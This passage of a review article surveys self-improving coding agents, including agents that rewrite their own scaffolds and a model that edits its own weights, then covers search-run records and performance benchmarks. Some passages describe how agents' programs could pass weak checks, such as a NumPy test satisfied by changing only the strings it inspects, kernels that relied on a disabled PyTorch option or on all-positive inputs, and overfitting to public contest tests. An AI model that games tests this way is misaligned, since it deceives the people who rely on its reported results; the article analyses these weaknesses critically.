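The version in which the starting agent makes every change is the most relevant to whether the system became better at improving agents. It has the same archive and rule for choosing parents as the full system, but finished 11 points behind it on SWE-bench and 10 points behind on Polyglot. In the full system, 51.3% of the agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in this version. Both results suggest that later agents were better than the starting agent at modifying agents.

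The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000. Part of the difference is probably because working agents are tested further and better agents cost more to run. Progress with the fixed improver slowed early, so more rounds might not have closed the gap, but nobody knows how it would have done with the same budget. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is unlikely to be luck. This is reasonable but indirect evidence for a better improver in coding.

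### Using the agents with other models and tests

If the changes only exploited one model or one benchmark, they should stop helping elsewhere. These are the results when Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents in new conditions:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
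| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements are general. The results of the agent evolved on SWE-bench support this well, since it doubled the score on a benchmark it had never encountered and gained more with a newer model than with its original one. The agent evolved on Polyglot provides much weaker evidence. With other models, it gained little more than one percentage point, or about three tasks out of 225. On SWE-bench, it solved about nine more tasks out of 200, which could be chance. It had evolved with o3-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, and many of its changes may have made up for weaknesses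 that the Claude models do not have.

### The Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines

The Darwin Gödel Machine rates a parent by its own score, but the search depends on parents with good descendants. The Huxley Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, therefore combines an agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 24 of 80, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 48 of 80. A scores higher on its own, 60% to 40%, but B scores higher when descendants are included, 56% to 36%.

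*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Huxley machine uses these counts to choose a parent. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred roughly on the combined success rate, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The distribution is wide when there are few results, so new agents sometimes become the parent. After each task, the machine also decides whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one, so it does not run 50 tests on an agent that looks hopeless after five.

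Liu and colleagues keep this method of choosing parents but change the evidence used for each edit. In the earlier systems, each edit is based on the log of one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare the agent's logs from two tasks, or compare its log with that of an agent from another branch that tried the same task. These logs already exist, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

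Liu and colleagues argue that comparing failed tasks makes it easier to find the faulty part of a scaffold. Suppose a failed task depends on eight parts, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a one in eight chance of picking the right one. If a second failed task has the same cause and shares only two of those parts with the first, the chance rises to one in two. The argument depends on both failures having the same cause, which is not known when the editor picks a part. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations, but they set the advantage of comparative edits by hand, so the simulations show only what would follow from such an advantage. Tests on real agents are needed to show that it exists.

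In those tests, an open model from Alibaba, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, went from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot through changes to its scaffold alone. With the same scaffold, the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 96.9%. Both scores are far above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, but that system used a much older model. The new system is much more capable, but Liu and colleagues themselves designed the changes to how the search chooses and informs its edits, so the higher scores are not evidence that an agent made itself a better improver.

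### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its tasks being similar to the work of editing an agent. If the task were writing poems, an agent that improved at it would probably be no better at changing its own code. The step in which o1 suggests improvements is also designed for coding and never changes.

Jenny Zhang led a second project that removes both restrictions. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a hyperagent as one editable program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as grading an exam, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own instructions. The first meta agent receives only the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left, and may change anything in the code. People still control the model's weights, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

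On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The new system's median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, and from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues then had it work on two other tasks in the same runs. In one, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

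These are the median scores on the held-out tests:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

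The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. The comparison with the human-designed reviewer is more informative. The hyperagents scored 0.08 higher, and the confidence interval for their score runs from 0.59 to 0.75. Their lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant in either task, but they had the practical benefit of not needing manual adaptation.

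On the robot task, the better agents wrote reward functions that made the robot jump. The system adapted by hand often wrote reward functions that only made the robot stand as tall as it could.

### Testing the improver separately

Zhang and colleagues also tested the meta agents directly, using a measure called improvement@k. A meta agent gets a task agent and may produce k new versions of it and its descendants. Improvement@k is the test score of the best new version minus that of the original, with the best version chosen on separate validation data. The meta agent stays fixed, so any difference between two meta agents comes from what they could do at the start.

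The experiment used k = 50 and a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The original meta agent and the fixed improver of the Darwin Gödel Machine both had a median improvement of 0. Agents evolved in the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also achieved little improvement. Hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot rewards achieved a large improvement. In a further test, nearly all of this benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent that came with it.

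This experiment is the strongest evidence so far that the improver itself got better, because it tests the improver separately from the program it works on, in a subject new to both. The evolved hyperagents had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had helped, and these should be useful for almost any task.

The test has an easy first step. The original task agent scored zero on grading, as it had on paper review, because its answers were in the wrong format. A meta agent that remembered to fix the format first would therefore have a large advantage over one that did not. That lesson would be useful, but less impressive than a general ability to improve programs. The test would be harder if the starting agent already answered in the right format.

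Other attempts have gone less well. *Infinity Machine*, a single-author preprint (Ganesan, 2026), describes a research agent that may rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes. A fixed program accepts a change only if scores on two sets of tasks fall by no more than a small margin and the cost is at most 1.5 times the old one. It holds any suspiciously large gain, above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, until a person has reviewed it. In six days the system produced four results in quantum information that, according to Ganesan, beat the published records. Under these rules, the agent tried only once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the attempt failed because it cost too much. Ganesan credits several of the results partly to changes he made to the system by hand.

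In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO changed its own rules of thumb for solving problems. According to the history in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the program's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. When a person intervenes between rounds, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the system.

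### A model that edits its own weights

The weights stay fixed in all these systems. Changing them usually takes more training. In SEAL, a 2025 system, the model writes its own training examples, but an ordinary training procedure still uses them to adjust the weights.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model change its weights without training. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its weights and to graded answers on mathematics practice problems. The model could write Python code to read and change the weights, and run itself up to 20 times to test a change. The software blocked all training tools.

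Most of the model's failures happened because it reached the length limit before finishing its answer. In one session, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, this happened with 80.5% of its answers. Of the answers it did finish, 96% were correct. In one case, with the higher limit used for the final tests, it repeated the same sentence 549 times.

The model looked for the cause in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It averaged these at layer 8 over 20 answers that finished and over 20 that did not. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, and the model then changed two of the layer's matrices by this rule:

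new W = W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

The matrix u uᵀ isolates the part of the output that lies along u, so the edit weakens that part by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which is weak evidence of a small gain. Fan and colleagues had chosen the statistical test in advance, and its p-value was 0.038, so an edit with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time.

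In a later version of the procedure, the software tested each edit once, on practice problems that the model could not use, before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. These raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, and the largest gain brought it to 63.8%. The first gain was not statistically significant, but the other two were very unlikely to be due to chance. The best edit simply added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens.

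Fan and colleagues report that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. If the sessions were independent, three edits of different quality would appear in order from worst to best one time in six by chance.

According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edited a small model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by stopping it from repeating itself endlessly. It could not improve another small model, which rarely repeated itself. The edited model seems mostly to have become better at ending its answers. This is useful, and unlike a longer prompt it adds no computation to later answers, but it is little evidence of whether a model could edit its weights to reason better. An earlier experiment at MIT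 supports the same conclusion.

### Repairing damage, and the effect of size

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by replacing eight rows of one matrix with random numbers. The copy then solved none of the 200 test problems. The original model examined the copy, found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model had also changed 19 undamaged matrices, and without those changes the copy would have scored 55.0%. The repair also worked for questions about images, although the model had tested it only on text.

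The damage was easy to find because the largest weight in the faulty matrix was 1,397 times the typical one, while no other output matrix had a ratio above about 162. Fan and colleagues had chosen such strong noise because weaker noise hardly affected the model's answers.

The smaller models in the same family did badly. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits. The models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights added random noise to their own weights and then solved nothing. The 4-billion model withdrew its edits at the end, but the 9-billion model submitted its edit, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

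Fan and colleagues conclude that models' ability to rewrite themselves emerges with scale. The self-improvement experiment gives this less support than it appears to, because the largest model also failed to improve itself under the token limit that all four sizes shared. It tested an edit and withdrew it. It succeeded only in sessions with a shorter token limit, which left time for more tests. The repair experiment is a better comparison because all four models had the same limits and only the largest succeeded, but each size had just one session.

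The preprint appeared in November 2026. On 26 November, an article by The Rio Times's automated newsroom reported finding no independent replication. If the results hold up, they support the claim of a better system, but nobody has tested whether the edited model is better than the original at editing weights.

### Whether improvement accelerates

Showing acceleration requires at least three successive improvers, each tested on the same starting program with the same budget. If they raised its score by 5, 7 and 12 points, for example, the step from one improver to the next would grow from 2 points to 5. The main transfer test in *Hyperagents* compares an original improver with an evolved one, which gives only one step. Zhang and colleagues also report that improvements from one run can accumulate in a later run in another setting. Acceleration requires this, but gains can also accumulate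 while getting smaller. They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

Benchmarks make it hard to measure whether a system is getting better at improving itself. An agent that solves 96.9% of Polyglot has about seven tasks left, so even a much better improver could add only three percentage points. Changes to the scaffold may also help less and less once the tools and prompts are good, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Darwin Gödel Machine can do no more than its underlying model allows. A system that also changed its weights might avoid this limit. The obvious next experiment is to let an edited model run the next session on itself and see whether it finds a better edit than the original did. Fan and colleagues list such further rounds as future work.

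## What the records of search runs show

Most of the results so far are final scores, which show how good the best program is but not how the search found it. If a circle-packing score rises from 2.60 to 2.63, the model may have written a new kind of algorithm or changed one number so that the old algorithm runs longer. On other tasks, the new program may simply fit the test cases better. Anyone deciding whether to pay for more search would want to know which happened.

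Finding out requires the full record of the run, with every candidate program, its parent, its score and the prompt that produced it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) published EvoTrace, a collection of such records, and EvoReplay, a software package that can rerun parts of them under changed conditions.

EvoTrace contains 121 runs and 10,672 different programs. The runs used OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA, which uses written lessons from earlier attempts to guide the next edits. Of the 16 tasks, six are mathematical problems in Python, including circle packing, and ten are contest problems in C++ from ALE-Bench. Each run lasted 100 rounds and used one of five language models.

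The best program in a run usually descends from the starting program in only a few steps. The median is six on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the budget goes to branches that don't lead to the best program. This somewhat overstates the waste, because programs on those branches can still appear as examples in later prompts.

### Nine kinds of edit

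Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine kinds:

| Kind of edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers, such as a step size |
| Local refinement | A detail inside an existing routine |
| Architectural change | The core algorithm |
| Composition | A new component joins the existing ones |
| Efficiency | The same results take less computation |
| Bug fix | A fault disappears |
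| Pruning | A component disappears |
| Refactor | The arrangement of the code, but not its behaviour |
| External dependency | The program gains or loses a software library |

A language model labelled every edit by kind, usually giving it more than one label. To check the model, one of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing its answers, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of them.

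Tuning was the most common kind of edit, but others were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues measured this with odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that an edit raises the score divided by the chance that it does not. The ratio was 1.55 for architectural changes, 1.61 for efficiency and 3.58 for external libraries. If 20% of ordinary edits raised the score, a ratio of 1.55 would mean that about 28% of architectural changes did.

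The figure for external libraries is the least reliable, because it comes from only 104 edits and this was the only kind of edit for which the model's labels failed the human check. Edits that add a library also tend to introduce a new algorithm. In one ShinkaEvolve run, for example, a single edit added two libraries and replaced the whole method. Tuning is still worthwhile, since it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits.

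### Deleted lines that return

Pelleriti and colleagues noticed in the records that models often restored code that an earlier edit had removed. In one run, a program's cooling rate, which controls how quickly a search stops accepting worse solutions, was 0.99992. The next edit changed it to 0.99988. The old line was back by the fifth round, gone again by the ninth, and back again by the fourteenth.

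To measure how often edits bring back deleted lines, EvoReplay lists every line that edits have deleted among a program's ancestors, then counts how many newly added lines match one. In the median run, about 30% of added lines did. The main text describes these as exact matches, but according to the appendix, the figure also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers.

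The share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of that rise is automatic, because the list of deleted lines can only get longer. Putting a line back can also be the right decision if deleting it made the program worse.

Selection might cause this repetition, since a search that keeps choosing similar parents may keep getting similar suggestions. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) therefore removed selection in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had a model edit a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit. The programs were written in a toy language and steered an agent around a grid. Two programs counted as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as "left" instead of "right".

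The median chain of edits visited about 10 structures, while chains of random edits visited about 143. The prompt's wording made a large difference. A request for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures over 30 repeats, while a request for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. Models also differed widely, though Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once. The repetition therefore seems to come partly from the model and the prompt, at least in a toy language that models have rarely seen in training.

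### Repeating a successful step

EvoTrace keeps the exact prompt behind each program, so Pelleriti and colleagues could test whether successes were repeatable. For each of 36 steps that they describe as new best programs, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. Typically, all ten new programs ran and passed the evaluator's checks, and none was identical to the original. The median score was 76% of the original program's score.

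Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. The claim about the program is well supported, but the 76% compares whole scores rather than gains. If a step raised the score from 90 to 100, a rerun that returned the parent unchanged would recover 90% of the score and none of the gain. Something similar happened in one of their examples, where the reruns reached 96% of the original score by going back to the parent.

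How good 76% is also depends on the task. For the 26 circles, it would be a score of about 2.00, which is worse than a plain grid of five rows of five circles. Some steps did repeat well, though. Reruns of one late improvement in circle packing scored almost exactly the same as the original.

### Structure and constants

A program can be split into its structure, s, and the constants in it, θ, so that p = s(θ). A circle-packing program might try 50 random arrangements, move circles in steps of 0.01 and stop after 1,000 moves. Then θ is (50, 0.01, 1,000), and s is the rest of the code. If f is the score, the best that this structure can do is

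ceiling(s) = the maximum of f(s(θ)) over all values of θ.

Pelleriti and colleagues define the tuning gap as

tuning gap = best score of the whole run − ceiling(s),

where s is the structure of an earlier program. Suppose a program from the middle of a run scores 0.80 and the run ends at 0.90. If new constants alone would take the earlier program to 0.88, the tuning gap is 0.02. The search gained 0.10 after that point, and tuning could have supplied 0.08 of it. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning does at least as well as the rest of the search.

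To estimate the ceiling, they asked a language model once for up to eight constants worth changing and a sensible range for each. They then tried 24 settings, choosing the first eight at random and the other 16 with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far. This alternative takes one call to a language model, while a full search run makes a median of 134.

Tuning raised the scores of 22 of 36 mid-run programs, made no difference to eight and lowered the scores of six. Scores can fall because the 24 settings need not include the original one. For 15 of the programs, Pelleriti and colleagues also compared the tuned version with the best program of the whole run, and the tuned version did as well or better in 13 cases. The largest difference was on a Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible.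 The best program of that run scored 0.521, while a tuned version of an earlier program scored 0.886.

The comparison leaves out 21 of the 36 programs, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 94%, depending on how those would have done. On the other hand, 24 trials will rarely find the best constants, so the measured gap probably overstates what later changes in structure contributed. The results suggest that on mathematical tasks, people could often stop a search early and let a standard tool tune the constants. They don't show that the search was unnecessary, since it produced the programs that were tuned.

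### Public and private scores

For the contest problems, the searches used public tests, but the contest organiser, AtCoder, judges entries on private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues scored the successive best programs on the private tests too, in 30 cases:

| System | Cases | Both scores rose | Public rose, private fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
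| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In the other 12 cases, the private score did not change. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts, three did. With so few cases, one result can move a system above or below the 30% threshold.

Six of the nine losses were small, at most 200 points on AtCoder's rating scale, and two of those were only one and three points. The large losses are more worrying. On one problem, OpenEvolve's private score rose by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Choosing programs by their results on a fixed set of tests is enough to cause this, even if nobody games the evaluator.

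### Choices that the score leaves open

A score ranks finished programs, but it doesn't determine whether to rewrite a program or adjust it, or when to stop. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested whether a short statement of values affects these choices. Their coding agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. Each session started from the code and notes saved by the previous one, so a run had a single line of descent and no archive.

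The agent's instructions included one of four statements, which Liang and colleagues based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values:

- **Openness:** prefer bold rewrites and keep several approaches alive.
- **Conservation:** take the smallest, best-tested step, and stop when the problem is solved.
- **Enhancement:** beat the existing record.
- **Transcendence:** write code that people can follow, and use no more than a fair share of the machine.

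The two controls were a sentence denying that the agent had any values and a placebo of similar length about things like birdsong and afternoon light. The experiment had 360 runs, ten per condition on each of six tasks. The agent never saw the tests that determined the final scores.

Pairing each of ten runs that had a value statement with each of the ten no-values runs gives 100 pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs the run with the statement won, counting a tie as half a win, and the average length of the finished programs. The win counts are derived from the effect sizes that Liang and colleagues report.

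| Task | Openness, wins | Conservation, wins | Openness, lines | Conservation, lines | No values, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem | 80 | 18 | 1,771 | 395 | 949 |
| Circle packing, many sizes | 80 | 38 | 1,541 | 832 | 958 |
| Matching product records | 64 | 21 | 1,128 | 506 | 507 |
| The game 2048 | 45 | 27 | 438 | 208 | 306 |
| Finding formulas for data | 75 | 67 | 2,022 | 890 | 1,053 |
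| Tetris with two shapes | 69 | 43 | 402 | 197 | 270 |

Across all six tasks, the openness runs did better than the no-values runs and the conservation runs did worse, and neither result is likely to be chance (p < 0.001 and p = 0.003). The evidence for single tasks is weaker. Of the 30 comparisons with the no-values runs, six were significant at the usual 5% level, when chance would produce one or two. One of those six was for the placebo, which did worse at 2048.

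The statements also changed how the programs searched. In the contest problem, the program has to draw a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. All ten openness programs searched among free shapes, while all ten conservation programs searched only shapes made of columns. For every statement whose runs included both methods, the programs that searched free shapes scored higher on average. However, language models that reviewed the code rated the openness programs less maintainable on average.

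The openness text includes an instruction to prefer rewrites, and the conservation text includes one to stop once a problem is solved. Both are advice about how to search, and the agent seems to have followed it, so the result is less strange than the word "values" makes it sound. The effect also depended on how much freedom the agent had. The averages of the six conditions spanned 1.81 standard deviations when the agent wrote the whole 2048 program, but 0.70 when it could only adjust the settings of a fixed search engine.

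The effect also depended on the model and on whether the agent could edit its own value statement. With Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, the openness and conservation conditions scored about the same on the contest problem. When the agent could edit the statement, the range of scores across conditions on that problem shrank to a third. Knowing the task and the evaluator is therefore not enough to predict what kind of program an agent will write, because a few sentences elsewhere in its instructions can change it.

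### How repeatable a run is

Runs with identical instructions also differ, and how much they differ depends on the task. In the no-values runs, the average packing of 26 circles scored 2.6332 and the best scored 2.6360, a difference of about 0.1%. When the same agent had to find formulas that fit data, the error was 0.011 in the median run and 0.00000001 in the best.

*ReVEL* (2026), which describes a search for better rules of thumb, reports ten runs on bin packing. The final results had a standard deviation of at most 0.16 percentage points, and the paper concludes that chance mostly affects the path a run takes rather than the quality of its result. The amount of variation also depends on the search system. In *TurboEvolve* (2026), which ran each method five times, the new system's scores varied less than OpenEvolve's on most tasks.

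Even modest variation can change which system looks best. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. One of the systems was AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. These are the results for two of the tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | System | Average run | Best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | EvoX | 2.6141 | 2.6360 |
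| Packing 26 circles | OpenEvolve | 2.5472 | 2.6234 |
| Packing 26 circles | AdaEvolve | 2.6137 | 2.6358 |
| Planning data transfers | EvoX | 0.00119 | 0.00182 |
| Planning data transfers | OpenEvolve | 0.00133 | 0.00152 |
| Planning data transfers | AdaEvolve | 0.00150 | 0.00159 |

The average OpenEvolve run on circle packing barely beats the simple grid with one small extra circle. On data transfers, EvoX has the worst average run but the best single run, so a paper that reports one run per system could easily rank the wrong system first. The ranking by the best of 40 runs is also uncertain, because it depends on one run from each system.

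Oved and colleagues recommend doing several runs, but found no general rule for dividing a fixed number of candidates between more runs and longer ones. When each system could try 800 candidates for a scheduler for language-model servers, OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds, and EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds.

Scoring a candidate only once makes its result even less repeatable. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), an experiment with small models, the main scores fell by 5–7% when the researchers averaged five runs instead of relying on one. A drop like this is expected when a search selects candidates that scored well partly by luck.

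For many tasks, a few runs with the same model and search system roughly predict the next run's score. They are much less useful for predicting the program that will reach it, and on tasks like finding formulas even the score is hard to predict. The evidence is still thin, with 36 repeated steps, 15 full tuning comparisons and mostly five to 40 runs per condition. The search records also come from open systems and runs of 100 or 200 rounds. Outsiders cannot test whether AlphaEvolve's longer searches return to deleted code as often or depend as much on tuning.

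## Benchmark tests on existing software

Most of the programs in these experiments were short and had evaluators written in advance. The software that people rely on is usually much larger, and many other programs depend on it. To test coding agents on such software, researchers find a programmer's past change that made a project faster, restore the version from just before that change, and ask the agent to speed up the same work.

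Each task in a benchmark of this kind has four parts: the repository (the project's complete code), a workload (a script that runs the slow part), correctness tests, and the programmer's own change, which is the standard for comparison.

### GSO

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks from ten projects, with 70 of the tasks from NumPy and pandas, two Python libraries for numerical work and data analysis. A language model picked out past changes that seemed to improve speed and wrote test scripts for them. Shetty and colleagues ran the scripts before and after each change, kept the changes that made a significant difference on several scripts, and reviewed those by hand. The median expert change has 108 lines, compared with six in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of bug fixes from SWE-bench.

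One of the published scripts replaces words in a long text and in 1,000 random strings. It checks the result by comparing the shape of the output and the first five strings with those from the original program. A version of NumPy that replaced words only in the first five strings would pass this script, although other scripts for the same task might catch it.

The agent receives the code, one script, and an instruction not to tune the program for that script's inputs. It solves the task if its version passes the checks in all the scripts and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's version. Both versions run on the same machine, so the score depends little on the hardware.

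In the first tests, every model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in a single attempt, and GPT-4o solved none. The best model, Claude 4, kept the program working in about 70% of tasks, so most of its failures were programs that worked but weren't fast enough. Shetty and colleagues also gave two models ten attempts per task, and these solved about 15%. In the winter of 2025, the GSO team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so current agents probably do better.

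### SWE-fficiency

In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) collected 498 tasks from nine Python libraries and wrote the workloads by hand. When they had a language model write workloads from the expert's code change instead, 47% of its scripts showed no significant speed-up. They check correctness with the project's own unit tests that cover the changed code, an average of 54,000 per task.

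The score for a task is the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's. If the expert made the workload 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the score is 0.24. A change that breaks a test counts as no speed-up, and no task can score below 0.001. The final score is the harmonic mean of all the task scores.

The choice of mean can decide which system ranks first. Suppose two jobs take 10 seconds each. System A makes one job 10 times as fast and the other half as fast, while system B makes both twice as fast.

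| System | Speed-ups | Total time | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0.5 | 21 seconds | 5.25 | 2.24 | 0.95 |
| B | 2 and 2 | 10 seconds | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The harmonic mean is the number of jobs divided by the sum of 1/speed-up, so for A it is 2/(0.1 + 2) = 0.95. A ranks first on the other two means, even though it increases the jobs' total time from 20 seconds to 21. When all the jobs originally take the same time, the harmonic mean equals the speed-up in total time. GSO also uses the harmonic mean, to combine the scripts' speed-ups within a task.

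The harmonic mean has a drawback when it combines hundreds of tasks, because the worst ones dominate it. If an agent matched the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and got the minimum of 0.001 on the last, its final score would be

498/(497 + 1,000) = 0.33.

The largest expert speed-up in the collection is about 249,000-fold, so an agent could realistically get the minimum score by missing an improvement of that size.

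Ma and colleagues conclude that agents achieve less than 0.23 times the expert's speed-up on average. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 0.225. Agents often did much better than this on individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the expert on 43% of tasks. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52%, so it did better than the expert on a typical task, yet its score was only 0.148. That low score must come from tasks where it missed a large improvement or broke something. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, an audit of three benchmarks of this kind, also measures how much single tasks contribute to the scores, and it finds performance gaps that are not visible in the overall rankings.

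LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page, last updated in June 2026, lists a score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3, an open model. MiniMax reported this result itself.

### SWE-Perf

The 140 tasks in *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) come from more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project). The researchers use existing unit tests as the workload and tell the agent which functions to speed up. These tests take 0.28 seconds on average, so small disturbances can distort the results. The researchers therefore run each test 20 times, discard outliers, and credit the agent only with a gain that noise is unlikely to explain. To calculate this gain, they shorten the old running times by 1%, then 2%, and so on, and take the last percentage at which the new times are still significantly shorter.

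By this measure, the experts' changes cut running time by an average of 10.85%, a modest speed-up of about 1.12 times. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the open scaffold OpenHands, averaged 2.26%. The same model averaged 0.41% in Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. LLM Stats' *SWE-Perf* page lists one later result, a self-reported 3.1% for MiniMax M2.1, which is little evidence about current models.

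### KernelBench and its baseline

The usual benchmark for GPU kernels is KernelBench, by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025). It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole neural networks. It has no expert kernels to compare with, so PyTorch itself is the baseline. This baseline is hard to beat for many single operations, because PyTorch calls kernels that Nvidia's engineers have already optimised.

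The score, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the model's kernel gives correct results on five random inputs and is more than p times as fast as PyTorch. With p = 1 and one attempt per task, DeepSeek R1 scored 12% on single operations, 36% on sequences of operations and 2% on whole networks. OpenAI's o1 scored 10%, 24% and 12%. When models could revise their kernels using error messages and timings, the best results rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

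By 2026, leading models appeared to beat PyTorch on average. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of this lead came from the way the benchmark ran PyTorch. Recent Nvidia chips have special units that multiply matrices much faster but slightly less precisely. PyTorch uses these units for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if the programmer turns on an option, which the original benchmark left off. A generated kernel that used the units therefore looked much faster than PyTorch, although any user could have had the same speed by adding one line of code.

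Yunxiang Zhang and colleagues turned the option on and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. They gave seven models five attempts per task and counted the fastest correct kernel. These changes lowered the average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, from 1.43 to 0.88. On sequences of operations, the option alone lowered its average from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations than on sequences, lowering the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the option then lowered it to 0.90. Some kernels had worked only because every number in the original tests was positive.

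Despite its average of 0.88, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of tasks, and an engineer could use those kernels and keep PyTorch for the rest. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the special units by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on sequences of operations. However, 28% of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch did, and the comparison was with PyTorch's ordinary mode, not its optimising compiler. The models also couldn't run and revise their code. CUDA Agent can, but Zhang and colleagues expect many results from the original protocol to look quite different under theirs.

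This table compares the four benchmarks. The last two columns give the best score in each case. The later scores come from different models, sometimes tested under different rules.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Yardstick | What the score measures | First scores | Latest score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Expert's change | Tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed | under 5% | 25%, Claude Opus 4.5 |
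| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Expert's change | Agent's speed-up divided by the expert's | 0.225 | 0.348, MiniMax M3 |
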